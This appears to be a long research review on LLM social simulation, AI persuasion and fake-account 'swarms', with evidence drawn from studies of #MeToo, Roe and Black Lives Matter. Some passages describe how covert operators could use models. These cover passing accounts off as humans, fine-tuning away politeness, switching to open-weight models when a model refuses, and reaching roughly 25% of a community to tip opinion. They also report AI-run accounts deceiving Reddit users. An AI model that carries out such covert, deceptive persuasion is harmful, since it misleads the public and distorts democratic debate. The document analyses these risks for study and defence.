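GPT-3.5 and TextBlob scored both the real and the simulated tweets, and nobody asked the thousand users what they thought, so the test compares only two sets of automated scores. GPT-3.5's stance labels agreed with the hand check 93% of the time, which would be good in most settings. But only 2.2% of the #MeToo posts were anything other than supportive, so labeling errors could easily outnumber the posts that are hard to predict.

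Even perfect labels would describe only people who tweeted about a movement, so a simulation could match those people closely and still be wrong about the wider public.

The model's training data may also have included the outcomes of some of the events. Mou and colleagues used the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021, according to OpenAI. The #MeToo and Black Lives Matter weeks fall before that date, so the training data probably covered both. The *Roe* weeks, in May and June 2022, fall after it and are a cleaner test. In those weeks, the best formula reached 0.733 alone and 0.758 with the core users, a negligible gain. The core users seem to help weaker formulas far more. Bounded confidence, for example, rose from -0.776 to 0.361 when they were added.

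No independent team has produced a second set of results for these three movements, and the SocioVerse2 report only reprints the 2024 figures. In it, Zhang and colleagues note that stance F1 is "considerably lower" than accuracy but still conclude that the core users reproduce their real counterparts' positions.

### Newer tests of imitation

Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2026), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, tested how well a language model imitates politicians and ordinary users on X. They collected posts by American and German national legislators from the first half of 2023, along with replies from the public, and kept the most active accounts. They then had Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from 2024, write a politician's post on a given topic or a user's reply to a given post. In one condition they only prompted the model, as HiSim does, and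 in the other they fine-tuned it, training it further on real posts and replies.

One of their measures was BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences two texts share and runs from 0 to 1.

| BLEU score | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| English posts by politicians | 0.015 | 0.085 |
| English replies by users | 0.019 | 0.239 |
| German posts by politicians | 0.009 | 0.025 |
| German replies by users | 0.005 | 0.021 |

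BLEU is a harsh test because a person can express the same view in many ways. But the fine-tuned English replies were also closer to the real ones in meaning, emotion and sentiment. Prompted English posts were 1.6 times as long as the politicians' own, while fine-tuned ones were almost exactly the same length as the originals. German replies stayed far from the originals even after fine-tuning. The English collection had 17.8 million replies and the German one 185,000, and the underlying model had also been trained on much more English.

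The researchers also trained a separate model to predict whether a user would reply to a post. It was right 97% of the time in English and about 70% in German. Half the test cases were real replies, so always giving the same answer would score only 50%, which makes this a much better test than HiSim's. However, the researchers assumed that users had chosen to ignore every post they didn't answer. Many users may never have seen those posts, so the model could do well partly by learning which users see whose posts.

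Münker and colleagues conclude that prompting alone is often not enough, and that researchers should run a simulation only in the setting where they have tested its parts. By that standard, success with American political posts is little evidence that a simulation would work for a debate in another language.

Larger models have also struggled to predict what particular users will do. In *SoMe*, Xue, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models tools for searching through millions of posts, mostly in Chinese and English, and asked them to predict how real users would interact with a post and what they would comment. The best scores were 67 out of 100 for interactions and 58 for comments. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Qwen3 family, from 2024 and 2025. Qwen3-14B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card, scored 11 points higher than GPT-4o at predicting interactions.

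### Predicting how a group will answer

A simulation could get individuals wrong and still get the group right if the errors cancel out. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, tested this with 45 models and 20 sets of human data, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices. The models had to predict what share of a group chose each answer. The score measures how much closer the prediction is to the truth than an even split:

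score = 100 × (1 − error of the prediction ÷ error of an even split)

The error is the share of answers that would have to move to another option to make the two distributions match. Suppose 70% of people say yes and 30% say no. An even split has an error of 20 points. A model that predicts 80 to 20 has an error of 10 points and scores 50. One that predicts 90 to 10 scores 0, although it picked the right majority, and one that predicts 100 to 0 scores -50. (The benchmark itself divides by the average error of an even split across a whole dataset.)

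The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8. GPT-4.1 scored 34.6, and ten models scored below zero. Models predict what people say about themselves better than what they choose. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67 on one set of opinion-survey questions but only 5.5 on choices between risky gambles.

Two of the findings matter especially for simulating contested debates. Training a model to follow instructions improved its predictions by up to 40 points where people mostly agreed, but made them worse where people were most divided. The models also did worse when asked about a specific group instead of the whole population, by 1.2 points for groups defined by gender, 5.0 for those defined by politics and 9.9 for those defined by how religious they were. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ strongly, so these losses are probably near the upper limit. But groups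 also differ strongly on abortion, and a simulation of the *Roe* debate most needs to get politics and religion right.

Scores rose steadily with model size and correlated strongly with results on a demanding test of general knowledge (0.94 across eight models). Today's models are far stronger than those in the benchmark, so they would probably score higher. Giving models more time to reason did not help, and the researchers suspect that it makes the answers too rational.

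### Digital twins

A digital twin is a persona built from a large amount of data about one person. The best-known twins are the interview-based agents of 2024 described earlier, which matched people's survey answers almost as well as those people matched their own answers when asked again. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited people who had already answered more than 500 questions to take part in 19 new studies, and put the same new questions to their twins. The studies had 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article.

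| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing (same prompt for everyone) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's, as a proportion of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. The twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers. Using all the extra information about a person raised accuracy by 0.002 over using only 14 demographic facts, which is not a statistically significant difference. It did raise the correlation, but only to 0.197, which is still weak.

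The twins' average answers were not reliable either. They typically differed from the human averages by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues calculate is roughly the error expected from surveying ten people.

Their findings seem to clash with the earlier, more encouraging ones, but the two teams calculated correlations differently. The 2024 study compared each person with their agent across many questions. Suppose nearly everyone dislikes traffic jams and likes holidays. An agent that gives the typical answers will match its person well even if it was given no information about them. Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and checked whether people who scored higher than others had twins that also scored higher, which requires the twins to reflect how people differ from one another.

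Later work reached similar conclusions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) notes that earlier twins built from the same 500 questions matched people's answers about 88% as well as people matched their own when asked again, but reproduced only about half of the behavioral effects that researchers looked for. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could infer people's personalities from their writing. Many models stayed close to a typical profile. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only to a limited extent.

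### Too agreeable and too alike

Simulated people also tend to sound the same. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), a review, describes model-written text as longer, more polite and more articulate than human writing, and cites evidence that models exaggerate stereotypes when told to play a member of a group. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a review that found agents drifting toward an "average persona". Peng and colleagues found that simulated twins' answers varied less than those of the people they copied.

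Agreeable agents are a problem for studies of social movements because a crowd of them will reach consensus too easily. Larooij and Törnberg cite the million-agent platform OASIS, where agents followed other users' early likes and dislikes more than humans do. A test that used such agents to see whether a few hundred fake likes could sway a debate would probably exaggerate the effect.

### Can better data and models fix this?

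Zhang and colleagues think the quality of a simulation depends on the underlying model, the data behind it and the software that connects the two, all of which can improve. Evidence supports this view. Fine-tuning made a large difference to the English replies on X, and larger models predicted groups better. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) raised the accuracy of twins running on GPT-5.4 nano, a small recent model, from 57% to 62% just by choosing which of a person's past answers to show the model.

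The SocioVerse2 report also describes tests outside social media. In one, Zhang and colleagues replaced the rules in ten classic simulations with language models and got nearly the same results, but this only shows agreement with other simulations. A better test used 300 simulated firms to estimate a monthly index of American manufacturing. It covered 32 months after the end of the model's training data, so the model could not have memorized the answers, and the simulation added information that past values of the index could not provide. Carrying each firm's state over from one month to the next mattered most for estimating the level of the index. Removing the news or the differences between the firms' personas barely affected how well the simulation predicted monthly changes.

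Larooij and Törnberg doubt that realism is the main problem. They reviewed 35 studies and found that 15 relied entirely on subjective judgments, such as whether the agents seemed believable. Some researchers had a language model make the judgment. HiSim has stronger validation because it uses real tweets and is compared with older formulas. But Larooij and Törnberg argue that even studies with objective data rarely test the mechanism they are meant to explain. A simulation meant to show how a feed changes opinions should match how people respond to what they see, and matching the style of their posts does little to show that it does.

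Critics have long complained that a modeler with enough adjustable settings can make an agent-based model fit almost anything, and some researchers argue that language models make this problem worse. Anyone could at least read the rules of older models. A language model has billions of parameters, nobody can fully explain its answers, and its training data may include the studies that a researcher uses to check it. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) treats it as an open question whether language models suit social simulation.

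The two sides are closer than they may seem. Zhang and colleagues accept that "what if" experiments, which they consider the most valuable use of their platform, are hard to validate because the alternative never happened. Münker and colleagues support simulation, but only if it is tested against real data. The two sides still disagree about how far success on questions with known answers justifies trusting simulations on questions without them. Better models and data will probably keep raising scores on questions with known answers, but they can't supply the missing answers to the others.

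A more convincing test of HiSim would be to publish its forecast before a movement's next surge, then compare it with the forecast of a simple formula that is also given the news. Repeating this over many events would give far more evidence than three curves of 14 points each. So far, the results on #MeToo, *Roe* and Black Lives Matter show that HiSim can roughly reproduce some past changes in tone among people who tweeted, but not that it can predict how the public will react to something new.

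### Passing for a person is easier

The gaps between simulated and real users offer little reassurance about fake accounts, because a fake account only has to resemble a plausible person. A simulation meant to predict a population has to get the proportions right, including the people who disagree, stay silent or change their minds for odd reasons. If an agent playing a #MeToo supporter posts something its real counterpart would never have written, it has failed as a simulation, but a reader who comes across the post will see nothing wrong with it.

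Larooij and Törnberg cite research in which untrained readers struggled to tell model-written text from human writing, even though computer analysis can find clear differences. The judges in the 2022 silicon-sample study had the same trouble with text from GPT-3, which is far weaker than today's leading models.

An operator of fake accounts can also do things that a researcher can't, such as posting only the best drafts, using only the personas that the model plays well, and fine-tuning away the model's excessive politeness. Models lean toward support, but this hardly matters if every account is meant to support the same thing. Münker and colleagues decided not to release their models of individual users, partly because someone could use them to fabricate convincing posts and attribute them to real people.

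A message that works on polite, agreeable agents may fail with people, so testing messages on a simulated public first has limited value for an operator. But the operator can instead post several versions and watch how real users respond.

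## Can messages written by a model change minds on contested issues?

In experiments, ten or fifteen minutes of conversation with a language model often changes what people say they think about a political issue. Fake accounts rarely get that much of anyone's time, because they mostly write posts that people see for a moment in a feed. An account that hides its purpose may also have to introduce its opinions gradually. Nearly all the strong results come from open conversations with people who agreed to take part, so they are weak evidence about posts or slow covert campaigns.

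### Open conversations

The most demanding test so far is by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They set six leading models against human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a program. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics. After an adjustment for people's first ratings, the effect is:

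effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

The models moved people by about 13 points, further than any group of humans did.

| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Points they moved listeners | Models' lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
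| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The researchers calculated the last lead within one experiment and pooled several for the others, so the totals differ slightly.)

The human debaters, who included four world champions, got about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They were also coached by practicing against the model that had beaten them and looking up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by 1 point after the coaching, which could be due to chance.

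Many participants changed sides, which the average shift of 13 points doesn't show by itself. Among those who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking with a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human. However, the debaters had voted for the ten issues, choosing the positions they expected to argue most persuasively, and everyone else used the same list. The list therefore probably left out issues on which people rarely change their minds.

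Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. Among those who answered, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, talking to a model raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, a review for the research organization Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that gifts this small may not be a good guide to larger donations.

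*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on behavior. But according to Hackenburg and colleagues' summary of that work, effects on attitudes and on actions can be unrelated, and conversations packed with information do less to get people to act. A movement needs people to march, sign and donate, so a program that changes attitude ratings may not be good at recruiting for it.

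Two studies published in late 2025 found large effects with other designs. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which Hackenburg also led and *Science* published, tested 19 models on 707 political positions with 76,977 participants. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, puts the average shift at around 10 points. For one of the models, GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

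The other study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025, in *Nature*), tested chatbots that argued for leading candidates before national elections. According to a summary in Brewminate, a pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters almost 4 points toward Kamala Harris, and a pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters more than 2 points toward Trump. In Canada and Poland the average shift was about 10 points. A smaller American experiment on legalizing psychedelics produced shifts of roughly 10 to 14 points. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, so these results are harder to attribute to deception.

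Campaign advertising usually achieves much less. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which campaign ads changed vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, an effect that could have been zero. Dividing points on a rating scale by points of vote choice would be misleading because they are different units. But *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports direct comparisons, in experiments with 19,145 people, in which seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign ads. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

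### What makes a model persuasive

Models seem to win mainly by making more factual claims. In the contest with the debaters, a model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much listeners' opinions changed.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested this explanation by limiting a model to a debater's speed and reply length. The models normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the limited version wrote 55 words and took 92 seconds. Its claims fell to about 12 per conversation, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction also changed the length and speed of the replies, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of making fewer claims. It also doesn't show why more claims are more persuasive. A longer list may be more likely to include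 an argument that a particular listener finds convincing, or it may make the case seem strong.

The slowed version is the closest these experiments come to a fake account. Fifty-five words is about the length of a long tweet, and listeners rated the slowed version as more humanlike than the fast one. An account that answered everyone within a second would soon look suspicious, so operators who want their accounts to pass for people would have to give up most of models' advantage over experts. Their accounts would still persuade about as well as a coached champion debater and could talk to many people at once.

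Tailoring messages to individuals matters less than many people feared after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, harvested Facebook users' data. In the 2025 *Science* study, adapting arguments to a person's attitudes and demographics made them little more persuasive. Argyle and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no evidence that tailored messages did much better than a generic one. This makes personal profiles less valuable, but it also makes persuasion cheaper, because one good argument can serve a large audience.

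Larger models are more persuasive, but in the *Science* study, fine-tuning and prompting made more difference than size. The most effective instruction was to provide a lot of information. An operator who can't get the best model could therefore partly compensate by training a weaker one to persuade.

### The cost in accuracy

The methods that made models more persuasive in the *Science* study also made them less accurate. *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, in Science News, reports that the chatbots that supplied the most information also supplied the most misinformation. David Rand, who worked on both 2025 studies, told the magazine that lies are not more compelling than the truth. More likely, a model that has to produce dozens of supporting facts runs out of good ones.

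Listeners are poor at noticing false claims. In the contest with the debaters, the share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners thought their partner had lied. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones.

Instructions to be truthful help, but only partly. Commenting on the election study, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warned that models can spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when told to stick to the truth, because their knowledge varies by subject (quoted in Nature Asia, 2025). Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. Models allowed to lie could raise belief in a theory as well as lower it, and people rated a model that promoted the theory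 as more informative than one that debunked it. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

These safeguards depend on whoever runs the model. A covert operator can leave out the instruction to be accurate and, if a model refuses, switch to an open-weight one, which anyone can download and change. In a finding from the study that is more encouraging for social media, debunking had a large positive effect on the mock posts participants wrote afterward, but promoting the conspiracy had little effect. People may come to believe a false story more without being keen to share it.

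### Are firmly held views harder to move?

There is little evidence on issues such as abortion, race and policing, and sexual harassment, and most of it is indirect. The experiments described so far did not focus on these three topics.

The best clue comes from the election study, in which chatbots moved Americans' views of Trump and Harris by 2 to 4 points, but views of Canadian and Polish candidates by around 10 and views on psychedelics by at least as much. This fits the idea that attitudes tied to identity move less, since many Americans treat their choice between Trump and Harris as part of who they are and few feel that way about psychedelics. It also fits a simpler explanation, that Americans had already heard most of the arguments about two famous candidates. Either explanation would apply to abortion, which Americans have argued about for half a century.

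PsyPost, in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, notes that opinions shifted even among people with strong partisan identities. But the shifts were in ratings of a candidate, and a person can rate an opposing candidate 4 points higher without considering voting for them. Argyle and colleagues found that messages that moderated people's attitudes had weaker and less consistent effects on how they were prepared to treat political opponents. A model might soften someone's position on police funding without reducing their hostility toward protesters.

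It may also be easier to make people doubt their views than to make them more committed. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes conversations about housing, immigration and economic policy in which a model tried to strengthen or weaken the participant's view. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but the attempts to strengthen those beliefs showed no sign of working. If this holds for social movements, an operator would find it easier to discourage a movement's supporters than to motivate them.

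The importance of factual claims is another reason to expect differences between the three movements. Disputes about policing involve a lot of statistics, which models are good at supplying. Much of the abortion debate is about the moral status of a fetus and a woman's right to control her body, and more facts may not help there. #MeToo depended on testimony. In the contest with the debaters, human persuaders who said they had relied mainly on stories, values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts. But a canvasser telling a story to a stranger is not much like a woman describing her own assault to people who know her. These experiments can't show how invented testimony would affect readers who believed it.

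### A single post

A post can persuade people who read it properly. The *Science* study compared conversation with a fixed message written by the same model. Conversation was 2.9 points (41%) more persuasive for GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) more persuasive for GPT-4.5, which implies that the fixed messages moved people by about 7 points.

Argyle and colleagues found even less benefit from interaction, as conversation added little to the effect of a single generic message. Small differences are easier to detect with tens of thousands of participants, which may explain part of the disagreement. In either case, an account that only posts and never joins a discussion would still have more than half of the effect measured in the laboratory on people who read its posts carefully.

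According to Stanford's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* (2025), political messages written by AI can be as persuasive as messages written by people. A political organization with a few competent writers can therefore already produce individual posts of similar quality, and the main advantage a model offers an operator is volume.

But the participants in these experiments were paid to read the messages. A person scrolling through a feed may look at a post for only a second or two, and many posts never appear on anyone's screen, so a message that shifts its readers' views by 7 points would not affect the people who skip it or never see it.

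### Weeks of covert steering

Slow, hidden persuasion worries people for a different reason. Someone who knows that a chatbot is arguing for a position can be on guard, but might not notice a slight push repeated for weeks. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this on 3,160 people, whom they randomly assigned to one of three conditions:

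- a chatbot that covertly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up
- the same chatbot without this change
- the unchanged chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with only two possible answers, the researchers put the effects at 1 and 21 percentage points. The open conversation's effect was about 11 times as large in standard deviations and 21 times as large in percentage points, so it is safer to conclude that the gap is large than to rely on an exact ratio.

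The covert effect, at 0.034 standard deviations, is very small and may not be real. If the three groups were equal in size, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations between two of them, though adjusting for people's earlier answers would reduce this noise.

The experiment tested hidden persuasion under the conditions of ordinary chatbot use, where an economic policy rarely comes up, so it doesn't show that a covert argument is weak once somebody reads it. A fake account has better opportunities to persuade than a chatbot, whose users choose the topic, because it can post wherever people are already arguing about the subject, such as in the replies under a #MeToo post. However, it also has to compete with everyone else in the thread.

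A model's unprompted political slant seems to matter even less. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* found that models had no detectable persuasive effect when answering in their usual way, but a clear one when explicitly instructed to argue for a side.

Posing as a person may also make a model less persuasive, contrary to the common assumption that disguise always helps. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to convince a machine. Exercise is not a very contentious subject, though, and a false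 identity could help a model far more in a debate about race or sexual assault, where people care who is speaking.

### From the laboratory to the feed

A campaign's effect depends on how many people pay attention as well as on how far they move:

average shift in the audience = share who engage × average shift among those who engage

In most laboratory experiments, nearly everyone engages with the model's messages. Outside the laboratory, the share can be tiny. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% of the people contacted replied. In the follow-up sample of Hackenburg and colleagues, the immediate effect was 12.9 points, of which 1.9 remained months later. If everyone who replied to the campaign had moved by 12.9 points and no one else had moved, the average shift among all the voters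 contacted would be about 0.2 points. With the 1.9 points that remained, it would be about 0.03.

Other evidence also points to low engagement. Discussing a news feature in *Science*, the Chinese outlet Huxiu says in *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026) that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI. Rand, quoted in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), says it is hard to get people to engage in the first place. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that 14 minutes of sustained conversation is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, and that differences in how many people see a message tend to matter more than differences in its persuasiveness.

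The cost of reaching people also limits how much money AI can save. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) accounted for both whether people receive a message and whether they accept it. According to Simon, they estimated a cost of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with a chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving is useful, but far smaller than the fall in the cost of writing messages. An operator of fake accounts spends less on reaching people than a campaign that buys ads or phone numbers, because posting is free, but has no guarantee that anyone will pay attention.

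In a real debate about *Roe v. Wade*, a campaign also faces opponents, and the next post in the feed may argue the opposite. In most of these experiments, nobody contradicted the model, and the researchers measured opinions immediately afterward. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections reversed the increase in conspiracy belief, although on a real platform the corrections would have to reach the same people. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) suggests that even brief teaching about AI offers some protection, but it is less clear that this would help against an account that readers take for a person.

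Tadepalli goes further and argues that persuasion by AI has not shown up in the real world at all. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, and Republicans, who did about 90% of that spending, lost badly and underperformed their polls. This is weak evidence about language models because ads differ from conversations, many other things affect elections, and nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the ads. The low reply rate to the text messages supports the argument better.

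The strongest evidence on the other side comes from the University of Zurich's covert experiment on Reddit, where, according to Linch, AI-run accounts changed minds more successfully than about 98% of real users. People go to the forum where they posted to have their views challenged, so the accounts did not have to overcome the unwillingness to listen that stops most political messages. Linch still places current AI somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion in the broad sense, giving more weight to its apparently modest effects in the world than to its success in experiments.

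Small effects can still matter when a contest is close. If a covert campaign changed the answers of 1% of a million voters, that would be 10,000 people, enough to decide some elections. This assumes that the campaign reaches all million voters and that the other side isn't running a similar one. Arguments about social movements seldom end in a single vote, but some do. Several US states, for example, held ballot measures on abortion after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe*.

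Repetition could also make up for weak messages. Suppose that each month's exposure adds a shift of s points and that a share r of the accumulated shift survives until the next month. The total then rises toward a limit:

limit = s ÷ (1 − r)

If r is 0.4, close to what the *Science* study found after one month, the effect of a conversation that shifts opinion by 10 points would level off at about 17 points if the conversation were repeated every month. The effect of a feed that shifts opinion by 0.1 points a month would level off at about 0.17. Under these assumptions, repetition sustains an effect but does not make a negligible one large. People may well respond less to the tenth repetition of an argument than to the first, which would lower the limit. They might also respond more if the same view seems to come from ten different people.

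## Can a crowd of fake accounts change what people take to be the majority view?

Fake accounts can probably mislead people about how many others hold a view. In small experiments, an apparent majority has also changed the opinions people express, even on a moral question. It is much less certain that fake accounts could do this to a large public, where real people keep contradicting them.

### The argument about swarms

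*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in 2026, sets out the main case for worry. Its 22 authors define a malicious AI swarm by five features: lasting identities, a shared goal, adaptation to responses, little human oversight and the ability to operate across several platforms.

Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeat one message on a fixed schedule. A swarm of language-model agents could instead introduce the same idea into many separate communities, in each community's style, and like the posts to make them look popular. Someone who sees the idea in several unrelated places may conclude that very different people agree on it. Schroeder and colleagues call this false agreement synthetic consensus. They expect people to adjust their opinions to fit it and then spread the idea themselves.

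The evidence for the different steps varies a lot.

| Step | Status in the paper |
|---|---|
| States run networks of false accounts | Documented, for example on Twitter in 2016 |
| Language models write persuasive, tailored text | Documented in laboratories |
| Deepfakes appear in election campaigns | Documented in 2024 in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the US |
| Thousands of AI personas coordinate with little supervision | Projected from advances in agent software |
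| People take the personas for a broad consensus and change their views | Projected |

Schroeder and colleagues call the harms of AI swarms "conditional claims that may materialize", depending partly on how platforms rank posts and earn money. In their own historical example, Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could remove the limits that human labor placed on that operation. But writing posts with less labor wouldn't help much if the same 1% of users saw most of them. A swarm would also have to reach communities that the Russian accounts never did.

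A later paper with the same lead author, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), finds "no clear evidence" that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. It distinguishes four levels of automation: people using AI to write posts, people directing sets of fake personas, agents that adapt a campaign with less supervision, and swarms that revise their own intermediate goals. It predicts that mixed teams of people and AI will come before full autonomy.

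### Fifty accounts, one opinion

People follow a majority for two main reasons. They take other people's opinions as evidence of what is true, and they want to fit in. Online, they judge what the majority thinks from visible posts and likes.

Feeling outnumbered can also make people say less, which makes their opinion look even rarer and silences more of them (*Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, 2025). Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann named this the spiral of silence in 1974. *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents* (2025) cites a 2014 Pew survey in which social media users were much more willing to speak up if they believed their network agreed with them. Fake accounts could therefore make a view look less popular without persuading anyone, because some of its real supporters would stop posting. Anonymity seems to weaken the effect, so a movement's pseudonymous members may be harder to silence.

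Suppose 40 people discuss a movement, and 30 of them support it. One opponent then joins with 50 accounts.

| | Support | Oppose | Share in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| People before the operator joins | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Accounts after the operator joins | 30 | 60 | 33% |
| People after the operator joins | 30 | 11 | 73% |

The operator has added one opinion, but a reader who counts accounts sees a large majority against the movement.

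Copies also spoil the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of an average of many judgments to beat most individual ones. If 50 people guess a number independently and each is typically off by 10, their errors partly cancel and the average is typically off by only about 1.4. The average of 50 copies of one guess is still off by 10. In general, if r is the average correlation between n voices:

effective number of independent voices = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

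With 50 voices, this formula gives 50 when r is 0 and 1 when r is 1. Even at a correlation of 0.1, 50 voices are equivalent to only about 8.5 independent ones. An operator can give each account its own slang, biography and posting hours, but this doesn't make the accounts' opinions any more independent.

### How large a minority has to be

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how many determined people it takes to overturn an established convention. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs and each typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost it if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers introduced confederates who always used a different one.

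In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of members, an average of 6% of the others were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% of the others adopted it. According to Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution*, four confederates in a group of 20 had no effect, but five were enough to convert everyone.

The researchers explain the sudden change with a simple model in which people remember roughly their last 12 encounters and choose the name most likely to match their partner's. If 15% of a group are confederates, the chance that they made up more than half of someone's last 12 partners is about 1 in 1,500. At 25%, it is about 1 in 70. Anyone who switches then exposes others to the new name, which can lead them to switch too.

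The 25% threshold is approximate. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, and no sizes in between were tested. Centola and colleagues also warn that 25% is not a universal value.

Centola told Scientific American that bots could act as the committed minority where people can't tell them from humans, and he applied the tipping point idea to Black Lives Matter and #MeToo. To reach the threshold of a quarter of a community, an operator needs one account for every three real members. A forum of 300 people would take 100 accounts, and a debate among a million would take more than 330,000, so small communities look far more exposed than national movements. However, platforms don't pair people at random, and a few prolific accounts can fill much of a feed, so counting members may be the wrong way to apply the threshold.

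Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, played a similar game with groups of 24 to 48 language-model agents, which chose letters instead of naming faces. The groups settled on shared conventions without central instruction. The committed minority needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% of the group (one agent among 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had adopted. Groups running on Llama 3.1 abandoned one convention with no committed minority.

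A critique argued that such behavior is indistinguishable from data leakage, meaning the models may be using material about these games from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) defends the findings but accepts the need for more work. Whoever is right, a threshold that ranges from 2% to 67% depending on the model can't be a guide to how people behave. Anyone who used simulated people to estimate how many fake accounts a campaign needs could get very different answers from different models.

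### People surrounded by AI voices

The clearest test of whether the number of voices matters by itself comes from *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 93 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. Every group heard the same arguments, so only the number of voices differed. When three agents disagreed with a participant, the participant moved an average of 0.51 points toward them on a six-point scale. A single agent had no such effect (-0.16). Five agents were no more persuasive than three, and more people in the five-agent group moved away from the agents' position.

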